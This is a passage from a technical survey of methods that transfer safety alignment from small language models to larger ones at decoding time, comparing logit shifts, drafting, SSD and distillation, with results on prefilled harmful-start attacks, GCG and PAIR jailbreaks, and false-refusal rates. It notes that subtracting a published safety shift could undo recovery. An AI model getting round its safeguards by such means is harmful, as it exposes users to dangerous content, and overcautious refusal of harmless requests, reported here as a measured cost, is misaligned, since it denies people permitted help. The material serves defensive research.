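The whole-answer version would do much better in this example. Suppose the harmful answer is long, the same ratios recur at each position, the "other" tokens also lead into the harmful answer, and all the models agree on the rest of a refusal once it has begun. Each further harmful token then reduces the answer's weight to about 4% of its previous value, while a refusal's one-in-a-million probability counts against it only once. Summing over the possible answers gives strong model B a 0.96 probability of refusing immediately, compared with 0.026 under the token-by-token version. Much of the failure to refuse therefore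 comes from the token-by-token approximation, and a method that looked even a few tokens ahead could avoid it.

A cruder solution is to strengthen the shift. Liu and colleagues multiply it by a constant $\alpha$, which they varied from 0.2 to 2. Doubling the shift squares the ratios in the table, so strong model B would refuse with probability 0.994. But as with amplification in WSPO, needless refusals would increase too. On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, answers kept becoming more truthful as $\alpha$ increased, but the share of informative answers peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$. Liu and colleagues suggest that too strong a shift makes the model more likely to decline to answer. Yu and colleagues, who train a strong model on shifted predictions, also found that moderate values worked best in maths and code.

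A provider could avoid this by strengthening the shift only when a guard model has flagged the text so far. The shift would then stay at normal strength on most harmless requests, though the provider would have to run a fourth model.

### Choosing among the strong model's own continuations

*Weak-to-Strong Search* uses the same log-ratio from the small models only to rank continuations, which the strong model writes from its own unmodified predictions. The search keeps $W$ partial answers at a time. In each round, the strong model extends each one in $K$ ways by $L$ tokens, and the search keeps the best $W$ of the $WK$ results by total log-ratio. In the sentiment and summary experiments, $W$ and $K$ were 4 and $L$ was 5.

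Ranking by totals brings back some of the look-ahead that emulated fine-tuning gives up. In the example, each harmful token adds about −3.8 to the total and the first word of a refusal adds 6.9, so any continuation that turned into a refusal would easily outrank those that didn't. But the search can only select a recovery if the strong model generates one. With these settings, the search samples 1,600 tokens over the next 100 positions. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a refusal, as with strong model A, the search finds a recovery about 80% of the time. With strong model B's one-in-a-million chance, it finds one about 0.16% of the time. Under the logit shift, strong model B would refuse within 100 tokens in 92% of cases, if the software samples.

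In principle, the developer could easily fix this limitation by adding a candidate that begins with a refusal in every round, and using the small models' log-ratio to score it against the strong model's own proposals. With a deeply aligned pair, the refusal would score highest after a harmful start but should not in the middle of a harmless answer. With a shallowly aligned pair, all the candidates would have log-ratios near zero, and the choice between them would be close to random.

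The published comparisons cover helpfulness, sentiment and summaries. On AlpacaEval 2, the search raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%, using guidance from a small model with a win rate of about 10%. Emulated fine-tuning gave little or no improvement over the strong models it could be applied to there, and its results were mostly between those of the weak and strong models. The search also did better on summaries. Emulated fine-tuning with a well-chosen strength did better on movie reviews that were supposed to sound positive, and the paper suggests that this task mainly requires swapping single words, such as "hate" for "love". Turning a harmful answer into a refusal seems more like the review task, since so much depends on one word, which is some reason to prefer the token-level shift for it.

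### Vocabulary and access

Adding scores token by token requires all three models to have the same vocabulary, so the small pair usually comes from the strong model's family. The method also can't use a reset token that the strong model lacks. *Weak-to-Strong Search* doesn't have this restriction because it can convert each proposed continuation to text and retokenize it for the small models.

The search also works with commercial models that return only text, and it raised GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's win rate from 16.0% to 20.1%. It compared chunks of 100 tokens to avoid sending the growing answer back too often. In a safety application, up to 100 further harmful tokens could therefore appear before the small models had any influence.

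Proxy-tuning needs the strong model's scores for the whole vocabulary, which commercial interfaces rarely provide. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5, whose interface returned only the five most likely tokens, by asking multiple-choice questions about recent news and shifting the scores of the four answer letters. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. This method wouldn't work after a harmful start, because the first word of a refusal is unlikely to be among the top five tokens. The interface also couldn't continue a partly written answer, so proxy-tuning could shift the scores only for the first token.

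### The cost of running three models

The small models slow generation less when the strong model is much larger than they are. On everyday factual questions, Mitchell and colleagues measured 9.3 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model alone and 6.1 with two 7-billion-parameter models added. Chawla and colleagues report that proxy-tuning slowed an 8-billion-parameter strong model about fivefold, similar to the other methods they compared.

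Mitchell and colleagues recovered the lost speed with speculative decoding. The small aligned model writes a block of several tokens, and the strong model and the small base model check the block all at once. The software keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and continues from there. Blocks of eight tokens raised the speed to 15.1 tokens per second, faster than the strong model alone, without changing the combined models' output.

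Speculative decoding works because the combined predictions are close to the small aligned model's at most positions. In one answer about the calories in cauliflower, they differed noticeably at only a few tokens, such as the calorie count. Because the comparison is with the small aligned model, these differences show where the large model's knowledge matters. They don't show how many of the large model's predictions alignment has to change, so they aren't evidence that alignment is shallow. After a harmful start, the combined predictions could differ from the small aligned model's at many more tokens, since the small model would propose refusals that the combined predictions rejected.

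Mitchell and colleagues also considered tokens to which the small base model gives almost no probability. The ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can then become huge for no good reason and promote a poor token. They tried a filter that sets the ratio to 1 for every token outside the small aligned model's likely choices. At the best setting, factual errors fell only from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer. The filter wouldn't help strong model B, because a refusal is the small aligned model's first choice there, so the refusal's ratio would stay at one in a thousand.

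### Which models to combine

The published experiments mostly add a shift to a strong base model, so the shift has to supply everything from ordinary politeness to refusals. To transfer only recovery, a developer could compute the shift relative to the small chat model from just before recovery training, the same reference suggested for WSPO. Adding that shift to a strong chat model that already refuses direct requests would mostly preserve the strong model's own way of answering ordinary questions. This is only a proposal based on the formula.

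Shifts from several pairs can also be added together. Yu and colleagues give a formula with a separate strength for each pair, although their experiments used only one pair per prompt, either maths or code. A provider could use the formula to combine a recovery pair with a pair that improves some skill. However, the skill pair might weaken the recovery if its training had made the small model more likely to continue whatever it had begun.

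The right strength may also depend on what the small pair has learned. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* found that, in image and video generators, some rewards needed a stronger shift than others, particularly those that depend on fine detail, which forms late in sampling.

None of these methods changes the strong model's weights, so a provider can update the small pair without retraining the strong model. But anyone who runs the strong model themselves can leave out the shift or even subtract it. If a strong model has learned to recover after a harmful start with the probabilities in the table, subtracting the deeply aligned pair's shift returns it exactly to strong model A. A shallow pair's shift would have no effect after the harmful start, so publishing both versions of a deeply aligned small model also gives attackers a more effective tool than a shallow pair would against strong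 models that share its vocabulary.

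## Letting a small aligned model write only the opening

Adding a logit shift requires running three models at every token. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose Weak-to-Strong Decoding, which needs less computation. A small aligned model writes the opening of the answer as ordinary text, and a large base model writes the rest by itself. The large model receives only this opening from the small one, so the method shows how much of the small model's alignment can be transferred through an opening.

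Song and colleagues based the design on an experiment with more than 700 prompts, each paired with a well-aligned answer. They kept the first 100 tokens of each answer and had base models write nine other openings of the same length. They then ranked the ten openings by how predictable each was to the base model, and again by the reward model score of the full answers that followed. The aligned openings ranked only around the middle for predictability, though they tended to lead to better answers. A good opening is therefore about as likely under a base model as many others, most of which are worse.

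They also measured how well the base models predicted the next 50 tokens at each point along the aligned answers. Predictions improved as the models read more of the answer, and most of the improvement came at the beginning. This matches what Qi and colleagues found, that three or more words of a refusal were enough to make base models mostly safe.

### When the large model takes over

The small model drafts up to 512 tokens, and the large model computes the probability it would have given to each of them. It takes over after the first token $i$ at which the geometric mean of the latest six probabilities reaches 0.8:

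$$\Big(\prod_{j=i-5}^{i}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\Big)^{1/6}\ge 0.8.$$

The software discards the rest of the draft. Writing an answer this way took between 0.84 and 1.03 times as long per token as using the large model alone. The two models exchange only text, so they don't need the same vocabulary, and a Llama model can write openings for a Gemma model.

The threshold is demanding because $0.8^6$ is about 0.26, so a single token with a probability below 0.26 blocks the switch even if the other five are certain. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the small model has to write at least seven tokens, and by then the refusal is usually well under way. Lyu and colleagues measured an average of about 0.5 in smaller Llama base models, so the switch probably needs an unusually predictable stretch of text. In a sample of 100 answers from AlpacaEval 2, Song and colleagues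 found that 57 switches came inside a detailed answer, such as a structured list, and 33 came while the small model was still analysing the question.

The rule measures only predictability, so it could accept a harmful draft as easily as a refusal. Song and colleagues warn that if a draft model started with nonsense, it would mislead the large model.

### Harmlessness scores near 100%

For the draft model, Song and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 chat model and trained it further with DPO on about 31,000 general prompts, including 2,175 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They then paired it with three large base models. The table shows harmlessness scores on held-out HH-RLHF prompts, along with accuracy on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a test of programming:

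| Large model | Harmlessness, alone | Harmlessness, with draft | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, with draft | HumanEval, alone | HumanEval, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 46.98% | 98.19% | 82.18% | 82.18% | 54.27% | 56.10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.73% | 98.49% | 82.34% | 82.49% | 51.83% | 53.05% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38.37% | 98.04% | 82.56% | 85.52% | 62.80% | 65.85% |

The extra training made the draft model slightly worse at maths and code. The large models avoided this loss because their weights never changed, and on maths problems they took over early.

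The harmlessness score is the share of comparisons in which a reward model preferred the system's answer to a reference answer, rather than the share of answers that were harmless. The reference answers seem easy to beat, since the unaligned Llama-3-70B won almost half of its comparisons. A prompt with a few well-written example answers was enough to raise its score to 85.50%. The reference answers probably come from HH-RLHF, a dataset of uneven quality. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) found toxic replies even among the answers the dataset marks as preferred, including one that tells the user to "get a new mom". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, also criticises the dataset's conception of harmlessness.

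Still, the gain is too large to dismiss. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 662 harmlessness prompts, in which the guided Llama-3-70B won on all but 12.

It is less clear how much each model contributed to that score. Song and colleagues limited answers on HH-RLHF to 512 tokens, which is also the longest draft they allowed, so the small model may have written much or all of some answers. They didn't plot the switch points for HH-RLHF, but they did for GSM8K, where most came early, and for AlpacaEval 2, where they came later. Refusals use stock phrases, so the large model might become confident quickly and take over early, but a short refusal could also end before the switch.

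On AlpacaEval 2, switching from the small model to a large one seems to have lowered quality. The draft model alone had a length-corrected win rate of 43.79% (shown in a chart by Song and colleagues), while the three guided models scored between 20% and 24%. Without the draft, the large models scored only 2% to 3%, so a good opening gave them part of the small model's helpfulness, but not all of it. Stricter switch rules, which keep the small model writing for longer, raised the scores. The same comparison isn't possible for safety, because the paper gives no harmlessness score for the draft model alone.

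### Why ordinary scores miss depth

The combined system scored 98% on harmlessness. If the small model wrote only the first ten tokens of each answer, the system reached that score even though the rest came from the unaligned predictions of a large model with no safety training of its own. If the small model wrote nearly everything, the score mostly measures the small model, and only on answers that it began itself. Either way, the score doesn't show whether the combined system could recover from a harmful start.

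An ordinary test includes only answers that the system writes from the beginning. Two systems could each open harmfully on one request in a thousand, with one always recovering and the other never recovering. On 662 prompts, the second would give an average of 0.7 more harmful answers than the first, too few to notice. A prefilling test on the same prompts would start every answer harmfully, and the attack success rate would be 0% for the first system and 100% for the second. This is why Qi and colleagues warn that shallow alignment can look safe in testing before release.

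Chawla and colleagues mixed a small aligned model's predictions into those of Llama-3.1-8B, using a strong mixing setting, and varied how far into the answer the mixing continued. The base model refused 17.5% of AdvBench requests. Mixing to a depth of 3 tokens raised the refusal rate to 92.7%, and increasing the depth to 20 raised it only to 97.3%. But the extra depth could be the only help left when an answer has a harmful start longer than three tokens.

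They also tried starting every answer with a fixed refusal, "I cannot comply with that request because". On adversarial requests, this did about as well as a setting of their method that used less compute. The two approaches differed mainly in how often they refused harmless requests. So on tests of this kind, the small model mostly helps by judging when to refuse, and a fixed phrase can supply the wording.

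### Harmful text after the switch

Song and colleagues didn't test harmful starts, but the design makes it possible to predict what would happen. If the large model takes over after token $k$, the probability of the finished answer is

$$\prod_{t\le k}p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\prod_{t>k}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

After the switch, every token has exactly the probability that the unaligned large model gives it, so the log-ratio against that model is zero no matter how deep the small model's alignment is. Unlike an opening alone, a logit shift from a deeply aligned small model could still push towards a refusal at that point.

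When the draft model hands over early, much of its ability can be lost. The draft model alone solved 77.26% of the GSM8K maths problems, but when it wrote openings for Gemma-2-2B, a weak base model, Gemma's accuracy rose only from 33.59% to 39.12%.

The closest safety experiment is in *ShallowDefend*, where a model writes an assessment and a decision before its reply. The researchers took 104 final turns from multi-turn attacks and forced the decision to be "REFUSE". Every reply was then safe, even from models without the paper's training. When they placed the first tokens of a real harmful reply after the decision, a handful of tokens removed most of this protection, and adding more did little further damage. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that models usually continue a harmful passage inserted into a refusal. The paper's training made the protection last longer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct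 but only slightly longer on Qwen3-8B. Both are already chat models, so a large base model would probably do no better.

### Harmful text before the switch

A deeply aligned small model could still help if the harm begins while it is writing. For example, if an attacker supplies the start of a harmful response and the software has the small model continue it, the small model would begin a refusal, and the large model would probably complete that refusal.

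But the switch rule could prevent this. If the six-token window includes the attacker's text, that text may be predictable enough to trigger the switch to the large model before the small model writes anything. The large model could also take over too early if the small model writes a few more harmful tokens before it recovers. A developer could start the window after the supplied text and have a guard model check the draft before the switch.

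Of the three remedies, constrained fine-tuning suits this method best because it preserves the small model's opening refusal, and the small model writes only the opening. Recovery training helps only if the harmful text comes before the switch to the large model. Reset tokens are easier to use here than with the other transfer methods, because the software can delete the token and the discarded text before passing the draft on, so the large model doesn't need the token in its vocabulary. This works only if the reset comes before the switch.

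### Letting the small model step in again

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let the small model write again later in the answer. The large base model writes until its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small aligned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues.

They chose this rule because base models tend to be uncertain where alignment changes the text. To test this, they looked for positions where the aligned model's first choice was not among the base model's top three tokens. A threshold of 0.5 caught more than 80% of these positions while selecting only 11% of all positions. On eleven benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the 70-billion-parameter base model averaged 57.9% with openings and later words from Llama-2-7B-Chat, slightly above the 56.7% of Meta's own 70-billion-parameter chat model. The small model usually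 supplied about a tenth of the tokens.

Fei and colleagues found that the small model's help made the base models much safer on ordinary prompts, but they did not test safety after a harmful start to the response. In that case, their rule would give a deeply aligned small model repeated chances to begin a refusal, but only where the large model is uncertain about what comes next. The small model would have no chance to intervene in the middle of a predictable harmful sentence, and most of its chances would probably come at the start of a new sentence or list item. If it then wrote "I", the large model might be uncertain about what follows, which would let the small model add "cannot". A shallowly aligned small model would have the same chances but would probably use them to continue the harmful answer.

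## A deeply aligned 1.1-billion-parameter model guiding larger ones

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025), by a different team from the one behind PACT, is the most direct test of whether a small model trained to recover after a harmful start can help larger models do the same. The team trained TinyLlama-1.1B, an open chat model, on recovery examples, in which a refusal follows up to 100 harmful tokens. They then used it to guide three larger chat models with fixed weights: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weaker safety. The method, SSD, requires the models to share a vocabulary, as these four do.

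### Averaging two predictions

At each step, SSD gives a possible next token $v$ the score

$$F(v)=P_{\mathrm{large}}(v)+\alpha\,\big(P_{\mathrm{small}}(v)-P_{\mathrm{large}}(v)\big).$$

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. In the experiments, the software always picked the token with the highest score.

Proxy-tuning takes the difference between a small model's predictions before and after alignment and adds it to the large model's predictions. SSD doesn't use an unaligned small model for comparison, so it pulls the large model towards everything TinyLlama predicts, including its poor arithmetic. In proxy-tuning, most of that weakness would cancel out, since safety training should barely change how a small model does arithmetic.

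In return, an average is much harder for a confident large model to override. In the worked example on logit shifts, strong model B refused after a harmful start with probability one in a million. The deeply aligned small model refused with probability 0.95, but its logit shift raised strong model B's refusal probability only to 0.026. Averaging with $\alpha=0.8$ raises it to 0.76, because the small model alone contributes $0.8\times0.95$.

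### Why no single weight works

With $\alpha=0.3$, the same average gives refusing a probability of 0.29 and continuing 0.67, so the software continues the harmful answer. Refusing gets the higher average only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.51. Suppose that, in a maths problem, the large model gives the right digit a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2, while the small model gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The right digit gets the higher average only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.42, so no fixed value of $\alpha$ works for both cases.

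These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues found the same conflict when they tried fixed values on Llama-2-13B. Small values left the model vulnerable to harmful starts of 20 tokens, and large values made it much worse at maths. Chawla and colleagues found a similar threshold for ordinary harmful requests when they averaged a small model's predictions into the first six tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The refusal rate rose from 38.0% at a weight of 0.10 to 91.0% at 0.50, and was no higher at 0.75.

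### Switching when the models disagree

SSD therefore changes $\alpha$ during the answer, depending on how often the two models agree. TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time and the large model processes them together, as in ordinary speculative decoding. SSD accepts a drafted token if it has the highest mixed score. The match ratio is the fraction of tokens in each seven-token block that TinyLlama drafted and SSD accepted. On a harmless request, both models answer and the ratio stays high. After a harmful start, the large model tends to continue while TinyLlama tends to refuse, so the ratio falls.

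Every answer begins under the intersection scheme, which favours usefulness. The software goes down both models' rankings until the two lists share ten tokens, then uses $\alpha=0.3$ (0.45 for Vicuna) to choose among them. If none of the large model's top few tokens is on the shared list, the software uses the large model's own top ten instead. This keeps good tokens that TinyLlama ranks too low.

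If the match ratio is 0.6 or less, meaning that at most four of the seven tokens matched, the software switches to the union scheme. It then chooses among the top ten tokens of each model, with $\alpha=0.8$ for the Llama-2 models and 2 for Vicuna. A refusal is now available even if the large model ranks it thousands of places down. (The pseudocode in the appendix prints the two branches the other way round, but the text and the diagram both pair low agreement with the union scheme.)

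The rule has some consequences that the paper doesn't discuss. The first check comes after seven tokens, so the large model can add a few more harmful words before TinyLlama has much influence. Once the union scheme starts, the mixture accepts most of TinyLlama's drafts, which raises the match ratio again. The software should then often return to the intersection scheme after a single block. By that point the answer contains several words of refusal, and a chat model will usually finish a refusal that is already in its context. TinyLlama may therefore need to write only the turn towards refusing. This resembles the previous section, where a small model wrote only the opening, but TinyLlama can also intervene after a harmful answer has begun.

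The threshold also falls by 0.1 after every block in which the scheme stays the same. If an answer stays under the intersection scheme, then from the sixth check, at token 42, the software switches only if none of the block's seven tokens matched. An answer that turns harmful after that would get little help. Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold because the two models agree more as the text gets longer, but they tested only harm at the very beginning.

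More guidance can reduce safety. Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.6 under the intersection scheme raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B to 8.18% with a 20-token harmful start. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger mixture agrees with TinyLlama more often, which delays the switch to the union scheme.

### Attack success after harmful starts

The main test used the same 330 harmful requests and prefilled answers as Qi and colleagues, with Qwen-max, a model from Alibaba, as the judge. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained some of the larger models directly on recovery examples. In an appendix they repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, guided by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. These are the attack success rates:

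| Model | Version | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | original | 33.03% | 34.24% | 34.55% |
| | trained directly | 1.20% | 4.50% | 10.00% |
| | guided | 3.64% | 5.76% | 9.70% |
| Llama-2-13B | original | 25.15% | 32.42% | 27.88% |
| | guided | 3.33% | 5.45% | 8.18% |
| Vicuna-7B | original | 68.18% | 68.79% | 65.76% |
| | trained directly | 20.61% | 26.67% | 25.45% |
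| | guided | 10.91% | 10.30% | 14.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 46.73% | 49.84% | 50.16% |
| | trained directly | 0.91% | 1.52% | 2.42% |
| | guided | 2.52% | 5.85% | 4.67% |

Guiding Llama-2-7B with the small model worked almost as well as training it directly for deep alignment. Out of 330 requests, the guided model failed on about 12, 19 and 32 at the three lengths, and the directly trained one on about 4, 15 and 33. The guided 13B model, nearly twelve times the size of its guide, did just as well.

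The rate for the guided Llama-2 models more than doubled between 10 and 40 harmful tokens. The directly trained Llama-2-7B got worse even faster, so the rise probably comes more from the recovery training than from the transfer. All three lengths are well within the 100 tokens covered by the training. Beyond that range, the guide would presumably weaken further, as Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' recovery-trained Gemma-2 did. Once TinyLlama continues the harmful answer too, its predictions agree with the large model's and the software does not switch.

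The attack success rate for Llama-2-7B with 20 harmful tokens and the standard settings is 5.76% in the main table but 4.50% in a table of alternative settings. The 4.50% and the average harmfulness score listed with it, 1.28, are identical to the numbers for the directly trained model. It is also the only attack success rate for harmful starts in that table that doesn't correspond to a whole number of requests out of 330. The 4.50% therefore looks like a copying mistake, and 5.76% is more likely to be right.

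### How much of this is transferred depth?

A comparison with SafeDecoding, an earlier method, suggests that the small model's recovery training made the difference. SafeDecoding uses the same mixing formula, but its expert is a copy of the large model with extra refusal training, and it mixes only over the first few tokens. After harmful starts it barely helped, leaving Llama-2-7B at 33% to 35% and Vicuna at 65% to 69%. However, the two methods also differ in how long and how strongly they mix, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the expert's training.

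A cleaner test would run SSD with an ordinary TinyLlama that has had no recovery training. The formula suggests this would fail. A shallowly aligned TinyLlama would mostly continue the harmful answer too, so the match ratio would stay high, and even the union scheme would have little refusal probability to add. Wang and colleagues report neither this test nor the deeply aligned TinyLlama's own attack success rate, so it's unclear how much of its deep alignment was lost in the transfer. The appendix also doesn't say how the 1B guide in the Llama-3 experiment received its deep alignment.

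The large models were also chat models with some safety training of their own. Even Vicuna answered only 10.30% of the harmful requests on HEx-PHI when it began the answer itself, so SSD only had to add recovery to models that already tended to refuse. It is less clear whether SSD could make an unaligned base model recover, since such a model might go back to the harmful answer as soon as the software returned control to it.

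Vicuna's result needs a different reading from the others because with $\alpha=2$ the score is $2P_{\mathrm{small}}-P_{\mathrm{large}}$, which is no longer an average. Under the union scheme, a token therefore scores lower the more probability Vicuna gives it. A token to which Vicuna gives 0.9 and TinyLlama 0.4 scores −0.1, while a token to which Vicuna gives almost nothing and TinyLlama 0.3 scores about 0.6. SSD beat direct training here mostly because TinyLlama wrote the critical words by itself.

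Against attacks that change the prompt, guidance was less effective than training Vicuna directly. GCG's success rate fell from 86% to 10% with guidance and to 0% with direct training. For PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works, the rate fell from 80% to 18% with guidance and to 2% with direct training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference in conversational style between TinyLlama and Vicuna. This is plausible, because two models that phrase the same answer differently also have a low match ratio, which makes the ratio a less reliable sign of danger.

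In every case, the combined system has the deep alignment. Once the small model stops running, the large one is exactly as vulnerable as it was before.

### The cost in maths and false refusals

Direct training cost far more in maths than guidance did. The table shows scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Original | Trained directly | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.9% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | – | 26.5% |
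| Vicuna-7B | 24.6% | 11.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 10.3% | 75.2% |

Guidance still cut the 13B model's score by nearly a fifth. The match ratio can't distinguish a dangerous request from a difficult one. If TinyLlama can't do a calculation, the two models disagree, and the software may give more influence to the model that is worse at maths. A wider gap in ability should then cause a larger loss, which would explain why the 13B model lost more than the 7B one. Llama-3.1 lost only about 8% of its score, possibly because its 1B guide comes from a newer and more capable family.

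The directly trained Llama-3.1's drop from 81.8% to 10.3% probably has more to do with the training data than with recovery. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2 and Vicuna on the default data from Qi and colleagues, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the answers to the ordinary requests. Those answers clearly changed the style of Vicuna, which began to open with phrases such as "Of course! I'm happy to help". Training on the ordinary data alone had an even stronger effect on how engaging the judge found Vicuna's answers. If Llama-3.1 had the same data, it was learning to imitate a much weaker model. Its factuality score on general instructions also fell, from 4.80 to 3.77 out of 5, compared with 4.59 under guidance.

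False refusals may be another cause. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, refusals of GSM8K problems appeared after recovery training, and better-chosen harmless examples removed nearly all of them. SSD therefore beat only one recipe for direct training, and a more careful one could close much of the gap in maths.

Wang and colleagues measured false refusals on XSTest, but only for Llama-2-7B. As judged by a language model, the original model refused 20.0% of the harmless requests, the guided one 20.8% and the directly trained one 29.6%. A search for stock refusal phrases gave rates of 26.8%, 30.4% and 49.2%, respectively.

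The low rate under guidance is a little surprising, because the mechanism has no protection against an overcautious guide. If TinyLlama wrongly refused a harmless request that the large model would have answered, the match ratio would fall and the software would switch to the scheme that favours TinyLlama. TinyLlama must therefore have been fairly good at recognising these requests as harmless, or its disagreements with the large model must have been too brief to trigger the switch.

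SSD also cut the average time per token compared with the large model alone, by 8% on Vicuna, 11% on Llama-2-7B and 29% on Llama-2-13B, where running the small model takes relatively little compute. The measurement used only 50 prompts, ten from each of five datasets. A directly trained model can also use ordinary speculative decoding, so speed isn't a reason to prefer guidance to direct training.

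Ordinary speculative decoding wouldn't transfer any safety, because with an exact check it reproduces the large model's own output, and a deeply aligned draft model changes only the speed. SSD's protection comes from the mixing. The draft model does affect the answer in systems that gain extra speed by accepting drafts the large model wouldn't have chosen. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this looser acceptance raised attack success rates much faster than it lowered scores on ordinary tasks, and it proposes checking early draft tokens more strictly. With a deeply aligned draft model, looser acceptance might improve safety instead, but *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) points out that the work on SSD doesn't test whether a draft model's alignment can transfer through acceptance alone.

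### Larger and newer models

Wang, Zhu and Cheng guided models with up to 13 billion parameters, and they say limited computing resources kept them from trying Llama-2-70B. Tests of related methods have included models of that size, but they used jailbreak prompts instead of harmful starts.

In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 36 harmful prompts with refusals and 18 harmless ones. As in proxy-tuning, they then added the resulting change in its logits to the logits of larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. They tested this on versions of Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B that lacked their original safety training. Across seven kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 88% to 8% on the Qwen model and from 90% to 12% on the Llama model. Safety fine-tuning on a small model can therefore help protect a model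 about fifty to seventy times its size.

That signal is almost certainly shallow. The small model learned ordinary refusals, and the method itself fades with position. The shift's strength is

$$\alpha_t=10\,\big(1-e^{-10\,d_t}\big)\,e^{-0.05\,(t-1)},$$

where $d_t$ measures how much the two small models disagree about a list of refusal words. The last factor halves the strength about every 14 tokens, so by token 100 it is at most 0.07. Even a deeply aligned small pair could do little that far into an answer. The scoring wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it counts any answer that contains a stock refusal phrase as safe, whatever comes next.

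SecDecoding did less well when another team tested it on newer reasoning models. In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it cut the average success rate of attacks on Qwen3-32B from 65% to 22%, but raised false refusals on XSTest from 1% to 42%. It didn't help a 70-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, where the attack success rate was 51% before and 53% after. It also made both models roughly 40% slower.

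Xu and colleagues' own method drafts whole passages with a small model and uses the large model's activations to classify each passage as safe or unsafe. The software deletes an unsafe passage, inserts a reminder to refuse harmful requests, samples 20 new continuations and keeps the safest. The attack success rate fell to 7% on both models, with false refusals of 10% and 12%, and on ordinary tasks both ran about twice as fast as without a draft model. The safety judgement comes from the large model, so the method doesn't transfer alignment from the small one. But a similar classifier could trigger SSD's switch between schemes, and it would be less likely than the match ratio to flag a hard maths problem as an attack. It would still make mistakes. When Xu and colleagues had the software refuse outright at every warning, Qwen3-32B refused 73% of the harmless requests.

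Chawla and colleagues come closest to SSD's formula at a larger scale. For the first six tokens of each answer, they averaged the predictions of Llama-3.1-70B, a base model, with those of a 3-billion-parameter chat model. This raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 16.4% to 87.3%, but it also raised the false refusal rate on XSTest from 3.3% to 43.6%. False refusals also depend on the guide's size and quality. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the guided model, the false refusal rate on XSTest was 40.0% with a 7-billion-parameter guide and 78.9% with a half-billion-parameter guide.

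Mixing for six tokens wasn't always enough. A DeepSeek maths model began a refusal but then answered the harmful request, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. SSD has an advantage here because it keeps checking for disagreement, at least while its threshold remains high enough.

A small guide can also make a large model less safe. Chawla and colleagues applied the same mixture to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has safety training. On WildJailbreak, the share of answers that the benchmark's judge rated safe fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. Averaging brings in the small model's weaknesses in identifying harmful requests along with its tendency to refuse them, and the larger model was better at identifying harm in long, disguised requests. A guide trained for recovery could cause the same loss. A developer who wants only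 the recovery would do better to keep the mixing weight near zero until something other than the small model detects that the answer has turned harmful.

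## Distilling a small model's safety into larger students

SSD protects a large model only while the small one runs beside it. Distillation trains the large model's weights to reproduce the small model's predictions, so any protection should remain after the small model is removed. In October 2026, Shang and colleagues published the closest test of whether a small teacher can pass safety to larger students this way.

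### A teacher with safety in its pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) introduced the teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web documents for harmfulness before pretraining and rewrote the moderately harmful ones to explain the risks. They turned the most harmful into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and into educational articles about why such requests are wrong. The rewritten documents alone came to more than 100 billion tokens.

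Several models pretrained on different data received the same safety training and were then fine-tuned on GSM8K maths problems. Their attack success rate (ASR) was then 38.8% after pretraining on raw web text and 43.8% after pretraining on only the safest documents, so removing harmful text raised the rate. It fell to 33.6% with the rewritten documents added, 25.1% with the refusals and 20.0% with the educational articles.

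One of their tests resembles giving the model a harmful start. They reworded harmful requests as the beginnings of texts and had the base models complete them, before any chat training. The ordinary base model wrote harmful completions 44% of the time, and the safety-pretrained one 11%. The teacher therefore seems less likely than most base models to continue harmful text, though it may still do so sometimes.

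SafeLM is a poor general model. After chat training, it scores 26.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, while its ordinary counterpart, SmolLM2-1.7B, scores 49.6%. Maini and colleagues found no such loss when they compared SafeLM with a model they had pretrained on raw text, so the gap may come from other differences in how SafeLM and SmolLM2 were pretrained.

### The student writes and the teacher corrects

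Shang and colleagues took the opening of a text from the teacher's safety data and let the student continue it for up to 256 tokens. At each token, they compared the student's probabilities $\pi$ with the teacher's probabilities $p$ and minimised

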